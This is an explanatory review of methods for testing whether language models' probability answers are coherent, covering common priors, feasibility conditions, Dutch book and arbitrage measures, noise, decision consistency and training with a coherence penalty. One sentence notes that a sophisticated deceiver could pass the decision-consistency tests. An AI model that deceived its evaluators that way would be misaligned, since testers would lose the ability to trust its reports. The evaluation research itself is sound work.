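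Having one prior across roles means different things depending on what the roles do. Some roles provide evidence. A model told that it is a doctor in a region with malaria should give a feverish patient a higher chance of malaria than one told that it is a doctor in Norway. Other roles require the model to imitate someone. If a model gives a recession a probability of 0.7 when playing a pessimist and 0.2 when playing an optimist, both may be accurate reports of what such people would say. The two numbers don't conflict, because neither is the model's own estimate.

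The hard case is a role that supplies no evidence but still changes what the model presents as its own estimate. Here an argument by the economist Robin Hanson helps. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what people should think about where their priors came from. In the standard theory everyone's prior is the same in every state, so nobody can be uncertain about it. Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage, with a *pre-prior* that gives probabilities to combinations of ordinary events and assignments of priors to people. The condition Hanson proposes, called *pre-rationality*, is

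q(A given that I receive prior *p* and the others receive theirs) = *p*(A),

where q is my pre-prior and A is any ordinary event. In other words, learning which prior I was given should count as evidence, and it should lead me to exactly the probabilities in that prior.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model plays the optimist (heads) or the pessimist (tails). To satisfy the condition, its pre-prior must give a recession a probability of 0.2 given heads and 0.7 given tails, so it must treat the coin as evidence about the economy. If it instead treats the coin and the economy as independent, the two probabilities must be equal. By this standard, a model with one prior across roles may change its estimate with its role only as far as the choice of role is evidence about the outcome.

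Hanson gives a similar example in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He says that if you learned someone had just put a probe in your brain and changed your prior at random, you would probably want to reverse the change. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer set a parameter for its optimism. On Hanson's view, the AI should come to agree with the versions of itself that the programmer could have made instead.

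Pre-rational people can have different priors, but each must believe that their own prior came about in a special way that tied it to the facts, and that other people's priors didn't. Hanson thinks this is hard to reconcile with ordinary views about genes and upbringing.

The argument is disputed. Even *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, which finds the paper unusually interesting, says that it is not clearly right. One worry is that a pre-prior must come from somewhere too, which raises the same question again. This matters less for assigned roles, because the tester knows how the model got them and can also question the model without any role. A more practical difficulty is that the model may only be imitating the role. Before counting a gap between roles against the model, the tester has to make clear that the question is about the economy, not about what an optimist would say.

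### Asking the model what the context reveals

The tester can check whether the model treats the wording as evidence, instead of assuming that the wording is uninformative. To do this, the tester asks the model for the probability of a fall under each wording and for the *reverse conditionals*, which are how likely a questioner is to use each wording if the stock is going to fall and if it isn't.

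Under Morris's definition of a common prior, the model's answers in each context, multiplied by some positive weight for that context, must form a single joint distribution of contexts and outcomes. Its reverse answers, the probabilities of each context given the outcome, must produce the same distribution when multiplied by weights for "falls" and "doesn't fall". The warehouse and product example has the same structure, with the warehouse corresponding to the wording and the product to the outcome.

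The answers 0.40 and 0.62 correspond to odds of a fall of 0.67 and 1.63, which differ by a factor of 2.45. One prior can fit both only if the model's other answers imply that an approaching fall multiplies the odds of the second wording against the first by 2.45. For example, the model could answer that 71 percent of questioners use the second wording before a fall and 50 percent otherwise. A prior probability of about 0.53 for a fall would then fit all four answers.

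But suppose the model says that questioners choose each wording half of the time in both cases. It has now ruled out the excuse itself, and a bettor can make a sure profit:

| Bettor's trade | Falls, wording 1 | Falls, wording 2 | Doesn't fall, wording 1 | Doesn't fall, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1 claim on a fall at 0.40, off unless wording 1 | +0.60 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Sells 1 claim on a fall at 0.62, off unless wording 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.62 |
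| Sells 0.98 of a claim on wording 1 at 0.50, off unless the stock falls | −0.49 | +0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys 1.02 of a claim on wording 1 at 0.50, off if the stock falls | 0 | 0 | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Total | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The profit per unit of total stake is only 0.0275, a quarter of what the bettor would make if the tester declared the wordings equivalent. It is smaller because the tester assumes less, so part of the contradiction might lie in the answers about wording rather than in the model's forecasts.

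Probabilities that differ between wordings can still come from one prior if that prior treats wording as strong evidence. The prior then implies a specific relationship between how people word questions and the outcomes, which anyone with a record of both can check.

In the two-author example, these questions would distinguish the two readings. If a model's answers indicate that style predicts whether a *text* asserts the claim, its 0.8 and 0.2 are coherent as predictions of text. If its answers also indicate that a *user's* style is unrelated to traffic, the same numbers can't be its probabilities for the effect of the charge.

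The chance that anyone types one exact prompt is tiny and nearly impossible to judge, so the tester should ask which of a few listed wordings a questioner chose. The reverse questions also have their own wording, which could in principle be evidence too. The tester still has to assume that this wording is not evidence about the stock, but that is much easier to accept than the assumption it replaces.

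### When nobody knows what the contexts reveal

Some patterns of answers can't come from one prior, whatever the contexts reveal. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 in every context from one family and 0.3 in every context from another. Under one prior, the answers in each family must average to the event's prior probability, which can't be both 0.8 and 0.3.

Comparing averages does not detect every incoherence. Suppose the two families' answers are 0.8 and 0.3 half of the time, and 0.3 and 0.8 the other half. Both families average 0.55, but either answer determines the other. The disagreement would therefore be common knowledge, which Aumann's theorem rules out if they share a prior.

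Arieli and colleagues call a joint distribution of answers *feasible* if some common prior and some private information could produce it.

This can fail without an open disagreement. Suppose a tester asks a model the same 100 yes-or-no questions in two families of contexts. In each family, the model answers 0.8 to half of the questions and 0.2 to the other half, and each of the four combinations of answers occurs 25 times. If the answers in the first family are right on average, 40 of the 50 questions that got 0.8 there turn out "yes". Only 25 of those 50 also got 0.8 in the second family, so at least 15 of the 40 got 0.2 there. But if the answers in the second family are also right on average, only 10 of the 50 questions that got 0.2 there turn out "yes". The two sets of answers can't both be right on average, so they are not feasible.

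The general rule for two families works the same way. Choose any set S of answers from the first and any set T from the second. Then

P(first in S, second not in T) ≥ P(yes, first in S) − P(yes, second in T).

Each probability on the right-hand side can be calculated by multiplying each answer in the set by its frequency and adding the results. In the example, with S = {0.8} and T = {0.2}, the right-hand side is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 and the left-hand side is only 0.25. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved in 1995 that answers are feasible if they satisfy this inequality for every S and T, and also satisfy it with the families swapped. Arieli and colleagues recognized the inequality as a version of Aumann's theorem for knowledge that is only approximately common. The more consistently answers in S occur together with answers in T, the less the averages of the two sets may differ.

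If both families answer *r* half the time and 1 − *r* the other half, with *r* above one half, they must give the same answer in at least 2*r* − 1 of cases. For answers of 0.8 and 0.2, they must agree at least 60 percent of the time.

The rule allows frequent disagreement when the probabilities are moderate. Suppose we roll a fair die and ask for the probability that the number is odd. One family reveals whether the roll is in {1,3,4} or {2,5,6}, and the other reveals whether it is in {1,5,6} or {2,3,4}. In each family, the probability of an odd number is 2/3 after the first report and 1/3 after the second. The two families agree only if the roll is 1 or 2, so they disagree two times out of three, although every answer comes from the same prior. Frequent disagreement is therefore poor evidence of incoherence unless the probabilities are also close to 0 or 1.

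### The mediator's profit

For any number of families, Arieli and colleagues state the condition as a bound on a trader's profit. A mediator sells each family *i* a quantity *a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) of claims on "yes" at the family's own price *x*ᵢ. The quantity lies between −1 and 1, with a negative quantity for a purchase, and it may depend only on that family's answer. The answers are feasible if and only if, for every such plan,

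average of [ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ − max(0, Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)) ] ≤ 0.

The first sum is the money the mediator takes in, and the second term covers the worst outcome. If the mediator has sold more claims than they bought, they may have to pay out 1 on each extra claim. If they have bought more than they sold, the extra claims may be worthless. The bracket is therefore the mediator's lowest possible profit. Under a common prior every trade is fair, so the mediator's average profit is zero and the average of the bracket can't be positive.

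For the 100 questions, a mediator can sell one claim to the first family whenever it answers 0.8 and buy one from the second whenever it answers 0.2:

| Answers | Share of questions | Money taken in | Most the mediator may owe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 1/4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

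The average is 0.05, so the mediator profits over the whole set of questions however they turn out. Unlike a Dutch book, the plan can lose money on a single question.

Morris derives this condition from the no-trade theorem. The derivation starts with an outsider who has the full record of answers and outcomes. If people may bet only on the event itself, calibration of each person's answers in that record is necessary and sufficient to prevent the outsider from expecting a profit. Without the outcomes, the outsider needs a plan that profits on average whichever outcomes go with the answers, which is why the formula uses a worst case. Morris's version also covers questions with more than two possible outcomes.

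The condition holds if some set of outcomes could make all the families calibrated at once. For a finite record, a tester can check this with a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of "yes" outcomes for each combination of answers. The check is even easier when the tester knows the real outcomes. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) shows that the feasible distributions have a simple description when the analyst sees the answers separately for each true outcome, but not when the analyst sees two or more people's answers without the outcomes.

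Checking families in pairs isn't enough, as with common priors in general. If answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent across families, any two families can share a prior, but three can't all share one. With three families, a mediator who sells a claim to every family that answers above 2/3, and buys one from every family that answers below 1/3, makes at least 1/9 on average.

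Sessions about different events need another version of the rule. *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions* (Lang, 2023) covers the case where each person gives a probability for a different event and exactly one of the events will occur. Suppose three sessions each ask about a different one of three election candidates, and each session answers 2/3 half of the time and 0 the other half. The averages add up to 1, as they should. But if all three sessions always answer 2/3 at the same time, their probabilities add up to 2 whenever they do, so no common prior fits.

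A tester with many paraphrases may know only how many of them produced each answer. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) shows that the condition for the answers to come from one prior is then much simpler. If the prior probability is 1/2 and every paraphrase yields either 1/4 or 3/4, an average of 3/4 of the paraphrases must yield the higher answer when the event occurs, and an average of 1/4 when it doesn't. The share of high answers therefore has to vary from question to question. If the paraphrases split evenly on every question, no assumption about what the wordings reveal can reconcile the answers with one prior.

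One question is not enough to show that a difference between contexts is incoherence. Arieli and Babichenko cite Molavi's result that some common prior can explain any single collection of answers.

### How to sample the contexts

All these conditions apply to given frequencies of answers, but in a test of a model the tester controls those frequencies. In the footrace with the uniform prior, a tester who ran only sessions in which runner 1 had won would record 2/3 after "red" and 1/2 after "north" every time. By the rule above, no common prior could produce these answers, even though one did. To avoid this error, the tester has to draw the winner from the prior, with each runner equally likely. The pairs are then 2/3 and 1/2 in two-fifths of cases, 2/3 and 2/3 in one-fifth, and 1/2 and 2/3 in two-fifths, and this distribution is feasible.

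The condition avoids assumptions about what each context reveals, but requires the strongest of Molavi's three assumptions about how often contexts occur. Drawing real cases at random is a reasonable way to satisfy that assumption if the model can predict fairly well what such cases are like. If it can't, failing the condition may show only that the model mispredicted which contexts would occur. A tester can reduce this risk by describing the sampling procedure in the prompt.

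Corrao and Morris (2021), in *Common priors, Duality, and No-Trade*, offer a test that doesn't use frequencies. It starts from a list of the combinations of answers and outcomes that can occur, and checks whether a common prior could produce only those combinations. No such prior exists if and only if some plan of individually fair bets earns an outsider a profit in every combination on the list. For the families that always answer 0.8 and 0.3 in one order or the other, selling at 0.8 and buying at 0.3 earns 0.5 every time.

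The list must include every combination the prior allows, so the tester in the footrace would still be wrong to list only what happens when runner 1 wins. The test is also much weaker. Two families that each answer 0.8 or 0.2 would pass it even if they agreed on only one question in a hundred, as long as the list included both ways of agreeing and both ways of disagreeing.

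## Does a sure loss reveal incoherent beliefs or only incoherent answers?

Even after a tester has made sure that the contexts carry no relevant evidence, a bettor may still be able to make a sure profit from a model's answers. This could happen because the answers vary at random around coherent values, because the model has a stable belief but reports it badly, or because there is no single belief behind the answers. Andrews and Sarkar leave this open, describing coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

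### Random variation

Because the arbitrage profit can't be negative, random variation in a model's answers looks like incoherence. Suppose the answers average 0.60 for an event and 0.40 for its complement, but each answer is independently 0.04 too high or too low, with equal probability. The two answers then add up to 1.08 a quarter of the time, 0.92 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The profit per unit of stake is half the gap from 1, so it averages 0.02 even though the average answers are coherent.

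One remedy is to ask each question several times and average the answers before computing the profit. The resulting profit is never higher than the average of the profits computed separately for each set of answers, because the arbitrage profit is a convex function of the answers. Any fixed bet earns the same either way, but with separate sets the bettor can choose a different bet for each. In the example, averaging two answers to each question lowers the expected profit from 0.02 to 0.015, and averaging four lowers it to 0.011. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as many answers.

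A tester can also use half of the model's answers to choose the bet and the other half to price it. Once the stakes are fixed, the bettor's guaranteed profit is a constant minus the cost of the bets, so errors in the new prices cancel out on average, leaving the profit the bet would guarantee at the model's average answers. No bet can guarantee more than the arbitrage profit at those answers, so this method never overstates the arbitrage profit on average. It can understate that profit, because noise in the first half may lead the bettor to choose a less profitable bet.

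The expected results for the coherent model above, and for a second model with the same noise but average answers of 0.66 and 0.40, are:

| How the tester computes the profit | Average answers 0.60 and 0.40 | Average answers 0.66 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| From one answer to each question | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| From the average of two answers to each | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| By choosing the bet on one answer to each and pricing it on another | 0 | 0.015 |
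| Correct value | 0 | 0.030 |

The second model's first two answers add up to more than 1 three times out of four. When they do, the bettor sells both claims and makes 0.03 on average at the new prices. The rest of the time they add up to 0.98, so the bettor buys both claims and loses 0.03 on average. With more answers, both methods approach the correct value, one from above and the other from below, so reporting both makes sense. The sequential test of Reason and colleagues avoids the upward bias in a similar way, because the bettor fixes each bet before seeing the move it depends on.

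Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used a simpler check that needs only two answers to each question. They tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that answers with probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three, and they asked whether each label applied and whether it didn't. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average.

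To see how much of the violation was noise, they asked every question twice and compared the two sums. A systematic error is the same both times, so it cancels in the difference and leaves only noise, which is typically √2 times as large as the noise in one round. Dividing the typical difference by √2 gave a noise estimate of 0.013, a fifth of the violation. The direction of the errors also rules out noise as the main cause. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items, whereas random errors around coherent values would have left about half of the sums below 1.

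Paleka and colleagues assume a pattern of noise instead of measuring it. Besides the betting profit, they use a measure based on an imaginary forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often an event occurs. It counts how many standard deviations a set of answers lies from what this forecaster would give. If the forecaster ran 100 new simulations for each question, answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its complement would be off by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. With 1,000 simulations, they would be off by about 4.5. Nobody knows how many simulations a model's answer corresponds to, so Paleka and colleagues rescale the measure to remove that number and choose the threshold for failure themselves. The noise in a particular model's answers can be measured only by asking it the same questions repeatedly.

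Repeating the question doesn't help with rounding, because a model may round the same way every time. Suppose a coherent forecaster thinks three labels equally likely and rounds each 1/3 to 0.35. The total is 1.05, so a bettor who sells the forecaster a third of each claim makes about 0.017. Asking again reveals no noise. Even rounding to whole percentages can create a profit of up to 0.005, more than twice the average profit that Andrews and Sarkar found against GPT-OSS-120B when it answered to four decimal places.

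Models may also round more coarsely than the prompt requires. When Li and colleagues asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B to write down 960 probabilities, it used only eight different values, and 70 percent of its answers were 0.05 or 0.95. A tester who allows for rounding has to decide how wide a range each answer covers, which is unclear for an answer like "0.95" from such a model.

### Two ways of reading one model

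If noise and rounding don't explain the profit, the model may still have a coherent belief that it reports badly. Li and colleagues also read Qwen's probabilities from the chances it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. On the same 480 pairs of questions, the two methods gave these results:

| | First word | Written number |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
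| Average sum minus 1 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 4 | 47 |

The errors mostly go in opposite directions, although the model and the questions are the same. So if Qwen has one belief about each item, at least one of the methods measures it wrongly. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method used to read the model.

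A consistent distortion, such as a fixed pull towards one half, would be easy to undo. But if the distortion depends only on the probability, an event must get the same number however the question describes it. When exactly one of the labels X, Y and Z applies, "not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.012 between repeated answers. A single belief could produce this difference only if the distortion also depended on the wording. But if we allow any distortion that depends on the wording, a hidden coherent belief can explain any set of answers. The belief therefore has to explain something other than the reports, such as what the model does.

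### Do a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025.

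Their first test checks whether the stated probability contains all the model's information that is relevant to the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 have the disease but only 10 of the other 60 do, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet the decisions contain information that the probabilities leave out. If the decisions had used no information about the patients beyond the stated 0.3, both groups would have had the same rate of disease.

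All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often not by much. Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, first alone and then together with the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15 percent for Llama and about 5 percent for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with more reasoning. By task, the reduction averaged 16 percent on heart disease but only 2 percent on fever.

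A failure shows that the stated probability doesn't capture all of the belief behind the decision, but the same belief may still have produced both. Suppose a model's real probability of disease is 0.27 for some patients and 0.33 for others, and it diagnoses the disease only in the second group. If it rounds both numbers to 0.3 when it reports them, it fails the test.

The second test checks whether the model shifts towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises. Yamin and colleagues sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and used a linear program to look for any values of the actions that would make every shift go in that direction. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly failed.

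Yamin and colleagues prove that data pass both tests if and only if the data could have come from a roughly rational decision-maker who really believes the stated probabilities. The betting theorems have the same "if and only if" structure. A pass doesn't prove that the model is such a decision-maker, since a sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

Passing the decision tests doesn't show that a model's beliefs are coherent either, because those tests use only one probability per patient. When Yamin and colleagues checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, the models were usually much less consistent than a statistical baseline, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't reliably do well on this check. So a model could act on the same probabilities that a bettor can exploit, which would be the clearest case for calling its beliefs incoherent and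 not just its answers.

A decision may also conflict with a stated probability because the model failed to work out the best action. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models records of past cases and the penalty for each kind of mistake. If the penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed case, acting is best whenever the probability is above 0.3. When they told GPT-5.5 the probability and let it reason first, it reliably chose the best action. So when its decisions conflict with probabilities it stated in separate sessions, it probably used different estimates in the two sessions. Without reasoning, it chose the best action only 87 to 90 percent of the time even when told the probability, so some of the conflicts without reasoning are probably errors in choosing the action.

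Decisions depend on preferences as well as beliefs. A doctor who orders a test when the chance of disease is only 0.1 may think a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary test. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a follow-up by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, estimates the preferences that best explain a model's decisions given its stated probabilities. Many models behave fairly consistently by this standard, but they are often poor at describing those preferences or adopting the ones a user specifies.

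Andrews suggests a test that doesn't use stated probabilities. The model divides a budget between claims that pay out in different states, at prices that change from round to round. A theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact conditions under which all the model's choices fit one prior and one attitude to money that doesn't favour risk. For example, someone with such an attitude who buys more claims on rain than on dry weather when both cost the same can't think dry weather more likely. If the same person buys more claims on dry weather when those cost more, no single prior fits both choices. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such test on a language model.

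### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) look for a belief without assuming that any one answer states it correctly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying a werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, each in a separate session. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision.

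They then assumed that one hidden number per case lay behind all 16 answers, and that a higher number always made the answers that fit the event more likely. To test this, they inferred the number from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

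This is good evidence that capable models' probability reports and decisions have a common source, but it doesn't show that the source is coherent. A model that pulls every probability towards one half still ranks the cases correctly, but a bettor can exploit its numbers. The study also used the stated probabilities to set the scale of the hidden number, so distortions in the reports carry over to the hidden number. And each case involved only one event. The hidden numbers for "this patient has kidney disease" and "this patient doesn't" might each be stable but add up to 1.1. A tester could infer both numbers from decisions at varying odds and check whether they add up to 1.

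Smolin and Wilder did vary the odds for single events. In some questions they told the model to act if the probability was at least one third. In others they told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won 2 points or lost 1. All three call for acting at a probability of one third or more. Weaker models often needed a higher hidden number to accept the bet than to act under the other descriptions, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

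A further experiment raises the question of whether the hidden number is what the model believes in any one session. For each of 30 cases per area, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Part of the apparent noise between sessions is therefore a difference between conclusions that are each fairly stable within a session. If a model settles on 0.3 in half of its sessions and 0.7 in the other half, the average of 0.5 may be coherent with its other averages, even though the model didn't settle on 0.5 in any session.

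### Objections to Dutch book arguments

Long before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about whether a sure loss reveals anything about a person's beliefs. The traditional argument is that incoherent beliefs are irrational because they make a person willing to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. One objection is that the person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bettor. A bettor could also take the other side of every bet and give the person a sure gain, which Hajek calls a "Czech book". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hajek replies by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person can then also take a sure gain if offered one, so incoherence has no advantage.

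Attitudes to risk cause another problem, because someone may turn down a fair bet if losing would be a disaster. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already pointed out that people may not bother with trifling bets.

Bets can also be acceptable one at a time but not together. The encyclopedia describes a person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. They might happily risk 2 dollars on either of two bets but refuse to make both, because they might have to walk home. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) therefore lists as a separate premise that the fair price of two bets together is the sum of their separate prices. Defenders reply that the bets should pay in units of value to the person instead of money, although this assumes such values add up.

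On a popular reading of Ramsey, the sure loss in a Dutch book only illustrates the problem, which is that the person values the same prospect differently depending on how someone describes it. The philosopher David Christensen tried to remove the practical side of the argument by claiming that incoherent beliefs endorse a set of bets as fair when it can't be fair. Critics answer that beliefs endorse bets only in combination with preferences, so the fault can't lie in the beliefs alone.

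Most of these objections don't apply when the bets are used only for measurement. The model stakes nothing, so it has no money to lose, and refusing to bet wouldn't prevent the calculation. Even someone who rejects every premise about betting can interpret the arbitrage profit as the model's largest error relative to the nearest coherent forecast.

Objections about logical knowledge still apply. A person who can't tell whether a mathematical claim is a theorem may reasonably give it a probability of 0.5. If it is a theorem, it is true in every state, so a bettor can buy a bet on it at 0.5 and make a sure profit of 0.5. The 0.5 probability reflects the person's limited ability to prove theorems, and calling it a contradiction in their beliefs would be odd. A tester can avoid such cases by using events whose logical relations are easy to see, such as ranges of a stock's return.

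The philosopher Brian Hedden points out that treating a probability as a price assumes that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its complement 0.5, and judges a bet by weighting the possible gain by the probability of winning and the possible loss by the probability of losing. For a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, they break even at a price *q* where 0.6 × (1 − *q*) = 0.5 × *q*, which is about 0.545. For the same bet on the complement, they break even at about 0.455. These prices add up to 1, so no bettor can exploit them, even though the stated probabilities add up to 1.1.

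A model could likewise state incoherent probabilities and still choose its bets coherently. A user who treated its answers as prices would then lose the calculated profit, but the model would not if it chose the bets itself. A tester has to offer the model bets to find out which ones it would choose, so the objections about refusal and risk apply again. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were reluctant to bet. Distorted beliefs might explain their choices, but so could a dislike of risk, as Smolin and Wilder note.

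## Does training a model to avoid sure losses give it one prior?

The calculation that finds the best bet against a model also finds coherent answers close to the ones the model gave. Developers can replace the model's answers with these, or they can penalise the model during training for the profit a bettor could make. Either method can bring that profit close to zero on the questions it covers. It is much less clear that the model then answers other questions from the same prior.

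### Why correction lowers the total error

Treat a list of answers as a point *p*. The coherent lists form a convex set. Every state is a point *v* in that set, with a 1 for each event that occurs and a 0 for each that doesn't. *Projection* replaces *p* with the nearest coherent list, *g*. For any state *v*,

|*p* − *v*|² = |*p* − *g*|² + |*g* − *v*|² − 2(*p* − *g*)·(*v* − *g*).

The last product can't be positive. If it were, a small step from *g* towards *v* would lead to a point closer to *p*. Convexity keeps that step inside the coherent set, so *g* would not have been the nearest point. Therefore

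|*g* − *v*|² ≤ |*p* − *v*|² − |*p* − *g*|².

The total squared error (the Brier score times the number of questions) therefore falls in every state by at least the squared distance the answers moved.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that some coherent forecast beats any given incoherent one in every state. The result holds for every continuous scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their real probabilities, though the measure of distance between forecasts used in the proof depends on the rule. They also prove that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every state. The incoherent forecasts are therefore exactly those that some other forecast is certain to beat, and they are also exactly those that allow a Dutch book.

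Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example in which a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The nearest coherent answers are 0.45 and 0.45:

| Result | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
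|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5 percent | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by 1 to 5 percent | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Anything else | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guarantee covers the total error, not the error of each answer. If the candidate loses, projection raises the squared error of the first answer from 0.16 to about 0.20. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the right probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30, projection would make an already correct answer wrong. But the total squared distance from the right probabilities would still fall, from 0.04 to 0.025.

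Projection can also reduce the number of answers on the right side of 0.5. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.55 under one wording and 0.35 under another. Projection moves both to 0.45, which lowers the total squared error but puts both answers on the wrong side. This may be why Dragonevskiy got mixed results from projecting a small model's answers. Accuracy rose from 53 to 61 percent on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50 to 47 percent on pairs of paraphrases.

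### Correction in practice

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that uses hypothetical bets to correct its answers. It takes a question, generates a related one, such as its negation, and asks the model both. It then calculates the prices to which a bettor would move the two answers, and returns the new price for the original question. This correction made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the rule used for the correction, but not reliably more accurate.

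That is consistent with the theorem, because the guaranteed improvement is small. With the moving prices that Paleka and colleagues use, the bettor's profit equals the smallest possible improvement in the total logarithmic score. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation, that minimum is 0.010 across both questions. The forecaster also keeps only one of the corrected answers, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only in their total score.

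This procedure also doesn't always make the answers consistent. Suppose a model gives three successive paraphrases of a question probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the forecaster pairs each question with the next paraphrase, it answers about 0.55 to the first and 0.65 to the second. Repeating the correction helps, but each round doubles the number of questions, so four rounds require 16.

Yuan and colleagues try to work out which of two conflicting answers is better. They collected 1,587 forecasting questions from mid-2026, and another model wrote several logically related questions for each. GPT-5.1 answered every question separately after searching the web. A smaller Qwen model, which they had fine-tuned on earlier questions, then read the related answers together with GPT-5.1's reasoning and revised them. They compared this with simpler methods and with versions of their own that lacked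 one component:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in sums that should equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Fine-tuned model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Fine-tuned model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten answers to each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

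The penalty for inconsistency made the answers more coherent but no more accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy disappeared without the reasoning, which suggests that the gain came from re-examining the evidence. In the last row, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction, but its forecasts got worse. This is possible because the model didn't have to choose the nearest coherent answers, and because the Brier score here covers only the original questions.

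### Putting the bettor into training

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty, which, like the test itself, doesn't require knowing any outcomes. Training would raise the model's prices for claims the bettor buys and lower them for claims the bettor sells, because a small change in a claim's price changes the profit in proportion to the bettor's stake on it. Andrews suggests having a second model search for questions that expose contradictions, but reports no training experiments.

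The penalty is zero for every coherent set of answers, including absurd ones, so something else in training has to push the model towards true answers. Dragonevskiy's experiments show what can happen when nothing does.

The first experiment trained the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on facts with known answers. Four runs used only the facts. Four others added a penalty equal to the profit that the best possible bettor could make against pairs of the model's answers, either to a claim and its negation or to one claim in two formats. On new claims, the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.237 before training, 0.003 after training with the penalty, and 0.331 after training without it. Training on facts alone had therefore made the model less coherent.

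But half of the penalised runs collapsed and did no better than chance on questions that required combining several facts. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave everything a probability of about 0.5. In the other, its answers were extreme and consistent with each other but no longer depended on what was true.

A bettor with more kinds of bets could stop a model from answering 0.5 to everything. Those answers are coherent for a statement and its negation, but four mutually exclusive events at 0.5 each add up to 2. No bettor can stop a model from being certain of one state, because that is always coherent, even if the state is the wrong one. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) combines a coherence score with a reward for decisive answers, but this combination would also discourage only the 0.5 answers.

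The second experiment added a calibration term, which penalises the squared error on claims whose truth is known. Eight of the ten runs were stable, one clearly deteriorated, and one narrowly missed the required accuracy. The median profit on negation fell to 0.0015. Accuracy on new facts was 85 percent, compared with 83 percent after training on facts alone.

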